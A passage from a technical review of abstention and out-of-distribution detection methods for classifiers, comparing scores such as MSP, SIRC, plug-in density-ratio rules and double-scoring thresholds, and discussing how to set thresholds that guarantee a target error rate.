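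This is a worst case, and its second half applies only to pure OOD detection. A classifier choosing among nine equally likely classes is wrong eight times in nine, so a system should abstain if errors are also penalized. Complete reversals are uncommon on real photographs. Even on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, MSP usually scores inputs from new classes lower than inputs from known ones.

Other scores computed from the known classes have the same weakness. When Narasimhan and colleagues simulated four clusters of points and left one out of training, both MSP and the maximum logit tended to be higher for the unseen cluster than for the known ones. The gap between the top two probabilities can fail in the same way.

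### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis keep the softmax score and use a second score to lower it when the features look unusual. Their method, SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), computes

C = −(S₁max − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

Here S₁ is MSP or negative entropy, and S₁max is its maximum value. S₂ is either the L1 norm of the features or the negative of ViM's residual, and should be lower for OOD inputs. SIRC needs only ID data to set its constants. The constant a is three standard deviations below the mean of S₂, and b is one divided by that standard deviation.

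With MSP as S₁, an input with an MSP of 0.95 and an average S₂ scores −0.05 × 1.05, or about −0.05. If its S₂ is instead five standard deviations below average, the second factor rises to 8.4 and the score falls to −0.42. An input with an average S₂ would need an MSP of 0.60 to score that low. When S₂ is average or higher, the second factor is close to 1, so SIRC ranks inputs almost exactly as MSP does and keeps MSP's ability to catch ID errors.

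Because of the multiplication, an input with an MSP of exactly 1 gets the highest possible score, zero, however unusual its features are. This could be a problem for networks like the vision transformer in FD-Shifts, whose softmax values often rounded to 1.

Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD sets. They set each threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions and measured the percentage of other inputs it accepted. The SIRC column uses entropy and the residual.

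| Inputs that should be rejected | MSP | Energy | ViM | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID errors | 52.1 | 69.8 | 78.1 | 54.0 |
| Similar ImageNet classes | 59.7 | 68.7 | 80.3 | 58.9 |
| iNaturalist | 33.2 | 31.7 | 57.0 | 28.5 |
| Textures | 36.6 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 15.7 |
| Random noise | 56.8 | 29.1 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| Average of the nine OOD sets | 43.3 | 35.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

Energy and ViM accept fewer OOD inputs than MSP on average, but they accept many more misclassified inputs. SIRC accepts the fewest OOD inputs on average and only slightly more misclassified inputs than MSP. Part of its advantage comes from replacing MSP with entropy, which alone lowers the average share of OOD inputs accepted to 38.2%. Adding the residual lowers it by another eight points.

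SIRC also limits the harm from a useless second score. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone did worse than chance. Adding it to entropy through SIRC raised the share of accepted frames only from 17.6% to 18.1%. ViM, which adds the residual directly to the energy score, accepted 44.6% of the frames, compared with 14.2% for energy alone.

The best score depends on the share of OOD inputs and the relative penalty for accepting them. Xia and Bouganis varied both and found that MSP was best when ID errors made up most of the risk, while the other scores improved as OOD inputs became more common or the penalty increased. SIRC with entropy and the residual beat MSP over the widest range of settings. Energy and ViM beat MSP only on images very unlike the training data, such as textures and noise.

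### Estimating the density ratio

Narasimhan and colleagues replace the two unknowns in the optimal rule with estimates, so they call their methods plug-in estimators. The first version needs no OOD data. It uses MSP for the top probability and the reciprocal of an existing OOD score for the density ratio. They prove a bound on the extra loss, and this bound grows with the errors in the two estimates. However, scores such as the residual are designed to rank inputs, and their reciprocals are not guaranteed to be close to a density ratio.

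The table shows results on ImageNet with a pretrained ResNet-101. Half of the test inputs are OOD. The penalty is 0.75 for accepting an OOD input and 0.25 for accepting a misclassified ID input. Each figure is the penalty per accepted input, averaged over all rejection rates, so lower is better.

| OOD set | MSP | SIRC (residual) | Plug-in (residual) | Plug-in (L1 norm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
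| LSUN (scenes) | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.257 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.219 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

The plug-in rule with the residual is best on five of the eight sets but worse than plain MSP on the other three. With the L1 norm, it is worse than MSP on all eight. The rule is optimal only if the density ratio is accurate, and a poor estimate can give worse results than leaving the ratio out. SIRC with the residual gains less on the first five sets but is never more than 0.002 worse than MSP, so it is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what the OOD inputs will look like.

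The second version uses unlabelled images recorded during deployment, a mixture of ID and OOD. It trains the network to tell this mixture from known ID images, which gives an estimate of the mixture's density divided by the ID density. If a share π of the mixture is ID, the density ratio is then

p_out(x)/p_in(x) = (p_mix(x)/p_in(x) − π) / (1 − π)

For example, if 90% of the mixture is ID (π = 0.9), an image that is 0.9 times as likely in the mixture as in the ID data has a density ratio of zero, and one that is 1.4 times as likely has a density ratio of (1.4 − 0.9)/0.1 = 5. The method estimates π from images that are certain to be ID, which should be π times as likely in the mixture as in the ID data.

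Narasimhan and colleagues tested this version with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. When the mixture contained the same kind of OOD images as the test, the cost on Places was 0.199, compared with 0.338 for MSP and 0.318 for the better plug-in rule without OOD data. Most of the gain came from the extra images, since an existing training method that also used them reached 0.220. When the OOD images in the mixture came from a general web collection instead, the advantage could disappear. On house numbers, for example, the cost was 0.289, compared with 0.205 for the residual plug-in rule, which used no OOD images.

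### A straight line in two scores

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, set up the problem so that the share of OOD inputs in the stream does not matter. Their system must accept at least a share t of ID inputs, such as 90%. Subject to that, it minimises

(1 − α) × (selective risk on ID inputs) + α × (share of OOD inputs accepted)

where the user chooses α, the weight on OOD inputs. They prove that the optimal system computes

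s(x) = r(x) + [αt/(1 − α)] × p_out(x)/p_in(x)

and rejects inputs for which s is above a threshold. Here r(x) is the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong if the input is ID. The factor t appears because selective risk divides accepted errors by the share of ID inputs accepted. With α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the three inputs from the first table score 0.14, 0.29 and 0.46, so the most confident input is again the first to reject.

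If r is plotted against the density ratio, the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs is a straight line. The rule of Narasimhan and colleagues also has a straight boundary. SIRC's boundary is curved, so SIRC would be suboptimal even with perfect knowledge of both quantities.

Franc and colleagues also prove that if a learning method must choose between at least two different rejection rules using only ID data, it can't guarantee a nearly optimal result for every possible OOD distribution, however much ID data it has. The ID data don't depend on which OOD inputs arrive later, so the method makes the same choice even when two kinds of OOD input require different rules, as in the one-dimensional example of Li and colleagues.

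Franc and colleagues call it futile to seek an efficient learning method that uses only ID data and makes no assumptions about the distribution. Under the theorem, MSP or SIRC can still work well in a particular system, but whether they do depends on which OOD inputs the system receives.

Their own method, POSCOD, therefore also learns the density ratio from a mixture of ID and OOD images. It trains a logistic regression on the classifier's features to tell the ID set from the mixture. An ordinary logistic regression can give a probability close to 1 that an image came from the ID set, which cannot be correct because the mixture also contains ID images. If the two sets are the same size and half of the mixture is ID, even the most typical ID image has only a 2/3 chance of coming from the ID set. POSCOD adds a learned constant to the formula to account for this upper limit.

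The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Each figure is the quantity that Franc and colleagues minimise, with α = 0.5, averaged over all values of t and given as a percentage.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| Learned ratio alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| SIRC: MSP and GradNorm | 17.0 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
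| Linear: MSP and ReAct | 17.9 | 13.4 | 6.8 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| SIRC: MSP and learned ratio | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Linear: MSP and learned ratio | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

The detector in the second row was trained on the same kind of OOD images it must reject, but it is worse than MSP for abstention on four of the five sets because it cannot detect ID errors. A linear combination of its score and MSP gives a risk 41% to 64% lower than MSP alone.

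The gain will probably be smaller unless the recorded mixture closely resembles future inputs. POSCOD's training mixture used OOD images from the same dataset as the test images, and Lee and Kang's results suggest that most of such a gain is lost on a new OOD set.

SIRC's large deficit in the last two rows comes more from its settings than from its curved boundary. In a separate test, Franc and colleagues learned the ratio from labelled OOD images and tuned both rules on the test data. SIRC's risk on SSB-hard fell from 13.2% with its usual settings to 6.6%, close to the linear rule's 5.9%, and SIRC did slightly better than the linear rule on NINCO. Neither form is consistently better when existing OOD scores replace the learned ratio. The SIRC combination in the third row does better on SSB-hard and NINCO, and the linear one in the fourth row does better on the other three sets.

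### Modelling right and wrong predictions directly

The rules so far assume that an input from outside the ID distribution has no right answer, but the blurred cat has one. Its p_in(x) may be close to zero, so the optimal rule could reject it even though the classifier labels it correctly.

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) instead divides inputs by whether the classifier is right. Let p_c(x) be the density of x among inputs the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) its density among those it gets wrong, for whatever reason. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the best score is the likelihood ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x). Among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, a threshold on this ratio accepts the smallest share of errors.

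If all the shifted inputs come from new classes, every answer on them is wrong, and rearranging the likelihood ratio gives another rule that is linear in 1 − p and the density ratio. But the penalties are less flexible, because an accepted OOD input counts the same as any other error.

Heng and Soh prove that MSP ranks inputs optimally if it equals the true probability of being right. The same holds approximately for RLog, the gap between the top two logits, if the top two classes also have nearly all the probability. The first condition fails for the fox photographs, because the classifier assigns a probability of 0.90 to an answer that has a 9% chance of being right.

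They also propose two scores that estimate the likelihood ratio from the features of the training images. Δ-MDS fits one set of Gaussians to the images the classifier gets right and another to those it gets wrong, then compares an input's Mahalanobis distances to the two sets. Δ-KNN compares the input's distances to the nearest correctly classified images and the nearest misclassified ones. If these distances are 0.5 and 1.0, the score is log(1.0/0.5) = 0.69, and a higher score means more trust. Either score can be added to RLog, with a weight that keeps one from dominating the other.

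The table shows AURC in per cent, averaged over ordinary ImageNet and three covariate shifts: newly collected photographs, sketches and heavily corrupted images. Each shifted test also includes the ordinary images. CLIP and EVA are large pretrained models.

| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 11.5 | 5.4 | 16.5 |
| RLog | 7.4 | 4.1 | 16.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 13.9 | 5.6 | 39.9 |
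| Δ-MDS | 7.8 | 4.2 | 21.1 |
| Δ-KNN | 7.3 | 4.3 | 25.3 |
| Δ-MDS with RLog | 6.5 | 3.9 | 15.8 |
| Δ-KNN with RLog | 6.4 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| SIRC (L1 norm) | 19.1 | 5.9 | 31.3 |

Comparing right with wrong predictions greatly improves the Mahalanobis distance on all three models. The combined scores are the best throughout, but most of their advantage over MSP on CLIP and EVA comes from RLog. On the ResNet-50, the best combination beats MSP by only 0.7 points on average and is worse on sketches, at 24.1% against 23.4%. For a language model that rates product reviews from a shifted source, the best combination lowers AURC only slightly, from 13.9% to 13.6%.

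Heng and Soh's SIRC results are hard to reconcile with those of Xia and Bouganis. On unshifted ImageNet images, Heng and Soh report an AURC of 18.9% for SIRC on the ResNet-50, about twice MSP's 9.7%. Xia and Bouganis found that SIRC lowered the AUROC for detecting ID errors by less than 0.2 points. The formula also suggests a small effect, because the second factor stays below 2 unless S₂ is more than three standard deviations below average. The difference may therefore come from how Heng and Soh implemented SIRC, so their figures are weak evidence that it fails under covariate shift.

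Their own scores need examples of the classifier's errors, which are scarce when there are few labelled images. On ordinary ImageNet with CLIP, RLog alone has an AURC of 4.8%. Adding Δ-KNN lowers this to 4.0% with all the training images and to 4.6% with 1% of them, but barely changes it with 0.1%.

The training errors also contain no images from new classes, so the estimate of p_w(x) could miss them entirely. It did not in Heng and Soh's tests on four sets of new classes, where Δ-KNN with RLog lowered CLIP's average AURC from 11.6% with MSP to 8.3%, and Δ-MDS alone lowered EVA's from 8.2% to 5.7%. But the theorem of Franc and colleagues still applies, because both scores are learned only from ID images. Either score would be high for a new class whose features resemble those of correctly classified training images.

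## A 2026 benchmark with two scores and two thresholds

The optimal rules combine the chance of an error and the density ratio into one number with one threshold. A simpler design gives an error score and an OOD score separate thresholds, and the system answers only if both scores reach them. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) call this design double scoring and built a benchmark for it in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. The error score is usually MSP. The OOD score can come from any existing detector and doesn't have to be a good estimate of a density ratio.

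Even with perfect scores, two separate thresholds cannot reproduce the optimal rule. With the costs used earlier (c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.3), that rule rejects an input when 0.6 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × (density ratio) exceeds 0.1.

| Image | Top probability | Density ratio | Sum | Optimal decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.093 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.096 | Accept |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.120 | Reject |

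To accept images 1 and 2, a double-scoring system has to allow probabilities as low as 0.85 and ratios as high as 0.28. It then also accepts image 3, which has a moderate amount of both risks.

### DS-F1 and DS-AURC

A true accept is a correct answer that the system gives on an ID input. A false accept is a wrong answer it gives on an ID input, or any answer it gives on an OOD input. A false reject is a correct answer that it withholds.

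Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are true accepts. Recall is the number of true accepts divided by the number of ID inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × true accepts / (accepted inputs + ID inputs)

Suppose a system receives 200 OOD inputs and 1,000 ID inputs, of which the classifier gets 800 right. It accepts 700 of the right answers, 60 of the ID errors and 40 of the OOD inputs. Its precision is 700/800, its recall is 700/1,000, and its F1 is 1,400/1,800, or 77.8%. Even a perfect pair of scores would reach only 88.9%, because recall's denominator includes the 200 ID errors, which can't be true accepts, so a more accurate classifier would raise the maximum F1.

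DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test data. That pair can be much too permissive for a real system. Accepting one more input adds 1 to the denominator of F1, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right, so it raises F1 whenever the chance of a right answer is above half the current F1. At an F1 of 70%, maximizing F1 therefore means accepting any input with more than a 35% chance of being right. Chow's rule required an 80% chance in the earlier example, where an error cost £10 and a human check cost £2.

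DS-AURC extends the risk-coverage curve to two thresholds. Coverage here means the share of ID inputs accepted, not of all inputs, and selective risk counts every accepted OOD input as an error. A strict MSP threshold with a loose OOD threshold may give the same coverage as the reverse, but a different risk. At each coverage, DS-AURC uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk, then averages those risks over all coverages.

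### What the second score adds

The main tests use OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and a DeiT-B vision transformer for ImageNet. The table shows near-OOD results before the slash and far-OOD results after it. The "alone" columns show ordinary AURC and the "with MSP" columns show DS-AURC, both multiplied by 1,000. SIRC and the plug-in score already combine an error score and an OOD score into one number.

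| Score | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with MSP | ImageNet, alone | ImageNet, with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202.6 / 368.1 | 202.4 / 367.6 | 241.4 / 98.2 | 241.4 / 98.1 |
| ReAct | 213.5 / 336.0 | 199.6 / 331.4 | 290.8 / 131.9 | 239.3 / 93.4 |
| ViM | 270.5 / 359.4 | 198.4 / 321.1 | 299.9 / 139.8 | 231.7 / 81.9 |
| KNN | 220.8 / 347.1 | 197.3 / 334.7 | 261.2 / 102.7 | 229.3 / 79.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 339.5 / 464.7 | 201.8 / 355.1 | 252.5 / 99.2 | 226.2 / 77.3 |
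| SIRC (MSP, residual) | 198.9 / 354.7 | 197.2 / 353.1 | 245.2 / 102.9 | 241.0 / 98.1 |
| Plug-in (residual) | 199.3 / 357.4 | 198.8 / 356.9 | 245.5 / 102.6 | 241.0 / 98.1 |

Adding ViM to MSP lowers the CIFAR-100 figure by 2% on near-OOD and 13% on far-OOD, and the ImageNet figure by 4% and 17%. On CIFAR-100, SIRC with one threshold does as well as MSP and ViM with two on near-OOD, but is 34 points worse on far-OOD. On ImageNet, SIRC and the plug-in score are slightly worse than MSP alone, while the distance scores are the best ones to combine with MSP.

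A score that performs poorly alone can still work well when paired with another. On CIFAR-100, the Gram score, which compares correlations between a network's features, has the worst AURC of all when used alone (536/549). Paired with MSP, it gets 201.1/313.1, the best far-OOD result. The Gram score may identify a few kinds of image very well but rank everything else badly, in which case a loose threshold would keep the useful part.

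The F1 results are less encouraging. On CIFAR-100, MSP alone gets 67.4 on near-OOD and 57.0 on far-OOD, and the best second scores raise these to 67.7 and 59.2. On ImageNet, no second score adds more than 0.2 points on near-OOD or 0.6 on far-OOD. The second score therefore adds little at the permissive settings that produce high F1.

Another comparison in the paper is unreliable. Li, Sha and colleagues swapped the roles of the scores on CIFAR-100 and concluded that MSP makes a better error score than ReAct or ViM. But the system accepts an input only if both scores pass, so it makes no difference which one is called the error score. With ViM as the error score and MSP as the OOD score, DS-AURC was 673/684, far worse than with either score alone, which the paper's own proof rules out. With ReAct as the error score, the result was the same as for MSP alone, as if ReAct's threshold had rejected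 nothing. The program probably tried an unsuitable range of thresholds. The main results all use MSP as the error score and show no such contradiction.

### Better training with SURE+

The same paper proposes SURE+, a training recipe with four parts:

- RegMixup adds a loss on blends of two training images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.
- RegPixMix adds a loss on training images mixed repeatedly with texture images or with altered copies of themselves.
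- F-SAM trains the network so that small changes to its weights do not raise the loss much.
- For testing, a running average of the weights replaces the final ones, and one more pass over the training data updates the network's normalisation statistics.

SURE+ modifies an earlier recipe, SURE. The table gives DS-AURC for both on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Accuracy | MSP only | MSP and ReAct | MSP and KNN |
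|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 202.4 / 367.6 | 199.6 / 331.4 | 197.3 / 334.7 |
| SURE | 80.6% | 199.1 / 393.3 | 198.8 / 380.3 | 182.9 / 339.7 |
| SURE+ | 81.7% | 173.5 / 314.0 | 169.0 / 284.4 | 173.5 / 252.9 |

On near-OOD data, training with SURE+ lowers MSP's figure by 29 points, while adding a second score with ordinary training lowers it by at most 6. On far-OOD data, the gains from SURE+ and a second score add up, and the best result uses both.

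The SURE row shows why a joint test is useful. SURE lowered the AURC for ID errors alone from 61.6 to 44.6, but it also lowered MSP's AUROC on far-OOD images from 79% to 74%, and the joint far-OOD result got worse. Most of the recovery came from adding RegPixMix. One of the four far-OOD sets consists of textures, so some of that gain may come from training on similar pictures.

SURE+ lowered the errors-only AURC further, to 39.4. A perfect ranking would give an AURC of about 28 with the ordinary network and 18 with the SURE+ network, so higher accuracy accounts for roughly 10 points of the 22-point drop and better ranking for the rest.

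The recipe helps less on ImageNet. With DINOv3, a large pretrained vision transformer, it raised accuracy from 86.9% to 88.5% and lowered DS-AURC for MSP and ReAct from 146.4/39.3 to 144.7/31.6. A network trained with plain PixMix and paired with the Mahalanobis distance did better on near-OOD data, at 139.8.

### Why two scores can never look worse than one

A double-scoring system can ignore its second score by setting that score's threshold so low that it rejects nothing. The pairs of thresholds therefore include every single-threshold rule, and the best pair on the test data does at least as well as the best single threshold, even if the second score is a random number. Li, Sha and colleagues present this as a guarantee that double scoring "never worsens evaluation outcomes". The guarantee holds because the metrics are computed with the thresholds that work best on the test data, so it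 does not cover a system whose thresholds are already fixed.

DS-AURC allows even more freedom than DS-F1, because the evaluator can choose a new pair of thresholds at every coverage level after seeing which answers were wrong. To reproduce the curve, a designer would need to know all those pairs in advance.

Some of the apparent gain is due to chance. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) describes a "winner's curse", in which the threshold with the best F1 on a sample is not the best one in general. The paper's bound on the probability of a wrong choice grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and 100 possible thresholds per score make 10,000 pairs. The bound also shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, so more images usually solve this problem, but they don't help if the OOD inputs change after the designer has chosen the thresholds.

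### Thresholds chosen on CIFAR-10 and applied to MNIST

In one experiment, the researchers chose the thresholds without using the test data. They took a CIFAR-100 classifier, found the thresholds with the best F1 on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 images, and applied them to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with MNIST digits. The last column gives the best F1 possible on the MNIST test when the thresholds are chosen on that same test.

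| Scores | F1 on CIFAR-10 mix | F1 on MNIST mix, same thresholds | F1 on MNIST mix, best thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| MSP and ReAct | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Two scores still beat MSP alone when the thresholds are fixed beforehand, but by 1.6 points instead of the 4.7 measured with thresholds chosen in hindsight. In this test, setting one threshold well helped more than adding a second score, since MSP alone with the right threshold, at 27.2, beats the pair with carried-over thresholds.

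The pair also lost the most from the change of OOD data, 5.9 points compared with 2.8 for MSP. Its MSP threshold was 0.93 on the CIFAR-10 mix, but the best value on the MNIST mix was 0.37, and a lower ReAct threshold was also better there. The thresholds fixed on CIFAR-10 were therefore too strict for the MNIST mix, and the system withheld answers it could have given. The paper did not test the reverse, but thresholds chosen on MNIST and applied to CIFAR-10 would probably have been too loose and let more wrong answers through, which is the more dangerous mistake.

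The experiment covers one network, one pair of scores and one change of OOD data. The MNIST mix must also contain at least 3.7 OOD images (digits) for every ID image (CIFAR-100). This follows from MSP's best F1 of 27.2%, which cannot be lower than the F1 from accepting every image. That F1 is 2 × 0.773/(2 + r), where r is the number of OOD images per ID image. The best threshold for F1 depends on this ratio as well as on the content of the OOD images, so a system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs would need different thresholds again.

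A rejection threshold can fail even when nobody deliberately changes the data. In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) added a Mahalanobis distance to a cough detector and split one collection of recordings into two halves. A threshold tuned on the first half had an F1 of 82% there and 34% on the second. They had also defined the distance using coughs detected in the first half. New coughs tend to have larger distances than the coughs used to define the measure, which probably explains part of the fall. Designers should therefore fit the score and choose its threshold on separate data.

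### Fixing a policy beforehand

The ranking produced by a simple combination of scores may carry over to new OOD data better than its threshold does. Lee and Kang tested a detector with one adjustable constant. When they chose the constant on OpenOOD's validation outliers, test AUROC was not inflated on ImageNet or CIFAR-100. Choosing it on the test set itself inflated AUROC by only 0.5 and 1.5 points, respectively. But AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector can keep its AUROC and still reject far too many or too few inputs. More elaborate tuning is less safe, as *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) finds that performance can vary significantly with the OOD set used for tuning.

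DS-F1 and DS-AURC are therefore upper limits on the performance of a policy with two fixed thresholds. Choosing the thresholds on some OOD sets and measuring selective risk and coverage on others, including harder ones, gives a fairer estimate. The designer can also set the thresholds without OOD data by having each accept a chosen share of ID inputs. If each accepts 95% of ID inputs, the two together accept between 90% and 95%, depending on how much their rejections overlap.

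The second score is useful when it detects something the classifier's output misses. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) altered recordings of brain activity, for example by swapping electrode channels or changing the sampling rate. Scores from the classifier, including MSP and energy, largely failed to detect the changes. Scores from a separate generative model, trained on unlabelled recordings, did considerably better. Both kinds of score helped predict the classifier's errors, and Bomatter and Gouk recommend combining them. They assumed no access to OOD data when setting up the scores.

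Merging the scores leaves one threshold to set, but the merged score can still do worse than MSP. In Shin and Kim's covariate-shift tests, SIRC with the residual matched or beat MSP on excess AURC in 289 of 385 comparisons. In its worst comparison, its excess AURC (multiplied by 1,000) was 15 points higher than MSP's. The largest such gap for CANARY, Shin and Kim's own merged score, was 0.1 points.

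## Setting the threshold and holding the error rate after a shift

A score only ranks predictions. To decide when to abstain, the designer has to choose a threshold before the inputs arrive, without knowing which one will work best on them. Most of the comparisons so far don't include this step. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, test scores on ordinary images, covariate shifts and new classes together, which is close to what a deployed system receives. They find that MSP's ranking depends on the overall scale of the logits and propose scores based on gaps between raw logits. But they too compare whole risk-coverage curves computed on the test data, and they leave the choice of threshold to future work.

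### Four ways to set a threshold

A designer usually fixes one quantity and lets the others vary.

| Rule | Data needed | What the rule fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coverage | Unlabelled inputs | The share of inputs answered |
| Fixed ID acceptance | Unlabelled ID inputs | The share of ID inputs answered |
| Cost | Accurate class probabilities | The price of an abstention relative to an error |
| Target error rate | Labelled inputs | The selective risk |

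Fixed coverage suits an organisation with a set number of reviewers. To answer 80% of inputs, the designer scores a sample and sets the threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores. Fixed ID acceptance works the same way but uses only in-distribution (ID) inputs, as in FPR95. Neither rule limits how many of the answers are wrong.

The cost rule is Chow's, and it needs calibrated probabilities. In *ShiftGuard*, a study by Mitra Varun Gogulapati, a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average MSP of 98.1% but an accuracy of 92.4% on the same set of images. Chow's threshold applied to those raw values would accept too many errors. The fourth rule avoids this problem because it counts errors on labelled data and uses the score only to rank.

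### The same threshold with more unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, and its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and 60% of OOD inputs. The table compares a stream in which 1% of inputs are OOD with one in which 10% are.

| | 1% OOD | 10% OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ID inputs rejected | 495 | 450 |
| OOD inputs rejected | 40 | 400 |
| Total abstentions | 535 | 850 |
| OOD share of abstentions | 7% | 47% |
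| OOD inputs answered | 60 | 600 |
| Coverage | 94.7% | 91.5% |

In the first stream, a reviewer sees about 12 familiar inputs for every unfamiliar one.

The second stream leads to a much higher error rate, although the detector's AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both. If 5% of the accepted ID answers are wrong and the OOD inputs all show new classes, the system gives about 530 wrong answers in the first stream (5.6% of its answers) and about 1,030 in the second (11.2%). Coverage falls by only three points, so someone who monitored only the abstention rate could easily miss that the error rate had doubled. A rule that held coverage at 94.7% would raise the error rate further, because it would have to lower the threshold to accept more inputs.

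### A guarantee, step by step

Geifman and El-Yaniv choose a threshold for a target error rate as follows:

1. They take labelled images that the classifier did not train on, called the calibration set, and sort them by score.
2. They try the threshold that accepts the top half and count the errors among the accepted images.
3. They compute an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the rate at which so few errors would occur with only a small probability, δ′.
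4. If the bound is below the target, they lower the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise they raise it. Each new trial halves the remaining range.
5. They set δ′ to the total permitted chance of failure, δ, divided by the number of trials, because each trial is another opportunity to be misled by luck.

For example, take 1,000 calibration images, a target of 5% and a δ of 5%. The search needs ten trials, so δ′ is 0.5%. With invented error counts, it might begin like this:

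| Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.8% | Accept more |
| 750 | 20 | 2.7% | 4.6% | Accept more |
| 875 | 40 | 4.6% | 6.7% | Accept fewer |

The third threshold fails even though its observed error rate is below 5%, because 40 errors in 875 could also plausibly come from a system whose true rate is 6%. Many designers would accept this threshold and report that the target had been met. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated that shortcut with 200 calibration points and a 5% target. Depending on how common errors were, 49% to 73% of the resulting systems had error rates above 5% on new data.

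The table uses the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and also valid, but much looser. With 200 calibration points and a 10% target, Zhou and Wang calculate that the binomial bound requires 73 accepted points without an error, while Hoeffding's requires 380, which is more than the whole calibration set.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.1%. On CIFAR-10 with a 1% target, their system answered 79% of the test images with an error rate of 0.92%. But the bounds they report look too small for that δ. The system misclassified about 31 of the 3,911 calibration images it accepted, and the reported bound is 0.99%. A system with a true error rate of 0.99% would make 31 or fewer errors about 12% of the time, so the result falls far short of ruling out that rate with 99.9% confidence. Their own formula gives a bound of about 1.5%. The procedure is sound, but the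 published coverages are probably higher than a true 99.9% guarantee would allow.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration images are independent of one another and come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive. It also covers only the average error rate over all accepted inputs, not the error rate for a particular image or kind of image.

### ShiftGuard: confidence against feature distance

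*ShiftGuard* tests how much coverage such a guarantee allows when labelled data are scarce, and whether a feature distance helps. Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept separate sets for choosing the final network, computing class centres, combining scores and calibrating thresholds. The network classified 92.9% of the 10,000 test images correctly.

The study compares five scores: MSP, entropy, the distance from an image's features to the centre of its predicted class, and two combinations fitted by logistic regression. Each score has 21 candidate thresholds at each of three calibration sizes, which makes 315 rules. Gogulapati divides a δ of 5% among the rules so that the bounds hold for all of them at once.

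The table gives AUROC for ranking right above wrong predictions, then test coverage with a 5% target for each size of calibration set.

| Score | AUROC | 250 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 92.3% | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 92.3% | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| MSP and entropy | 92.4% | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 82.2% | 0% | 0% | 62.0% |
| All three | 88.1% | 0% | 67.7% | 80.6% |

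A coverage of 0% means that no threshold passed, so the system would abstain on everything.

A small calibration set leaves little room for error. With 250 images, the MSP rule accepted 178 without an error, which gives a bound of 4.80%. It needed at least 171 error-free images to qualify, and one error among the 178 would have raised the bound to about 6.1% and disqualified it.

Adding the distance did harm mainly among the most confident predictions. At 50% coverage, MSP accepted 8 errors and the three-score combination accepted 34. At 90% coverage, they accepted 283 and 286. Gogulapati suggests that logistic regression fits error probabilities rather than the ranking, so noise in the distance can reorder the many predictions whose MSP is close to 1. Shin and Kim's CANARY gained slightly from a distance, but it used a more refined one and gave MSP most of the weight. The ShiftGuard result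 comes from one training run on one dataset.

With 1,000 calibration images, the guarantee held, and MSP's error rate on the test set was 2.1%, well below the 5% target. With a looser threshold, MSP would have answered 93.7% of the images at an error rate of 4.4%, so guaranteeing the target reduced coverage by about nine points.

ShiftGuard includes no shifted data. The code can corrupt images, but the list of corruptions was empty for this run, and Gogulapati makes no claim about promised error rates under shift.

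### Identifying molecules from mass spectra

*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure to a much harder task. A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into fragments and records their masses as a spectrum, and a network then ranks up to 256 candidate molecules by how well they fit that spectrum. The best network ranked the right molecule first for only 17% of the test spectra.

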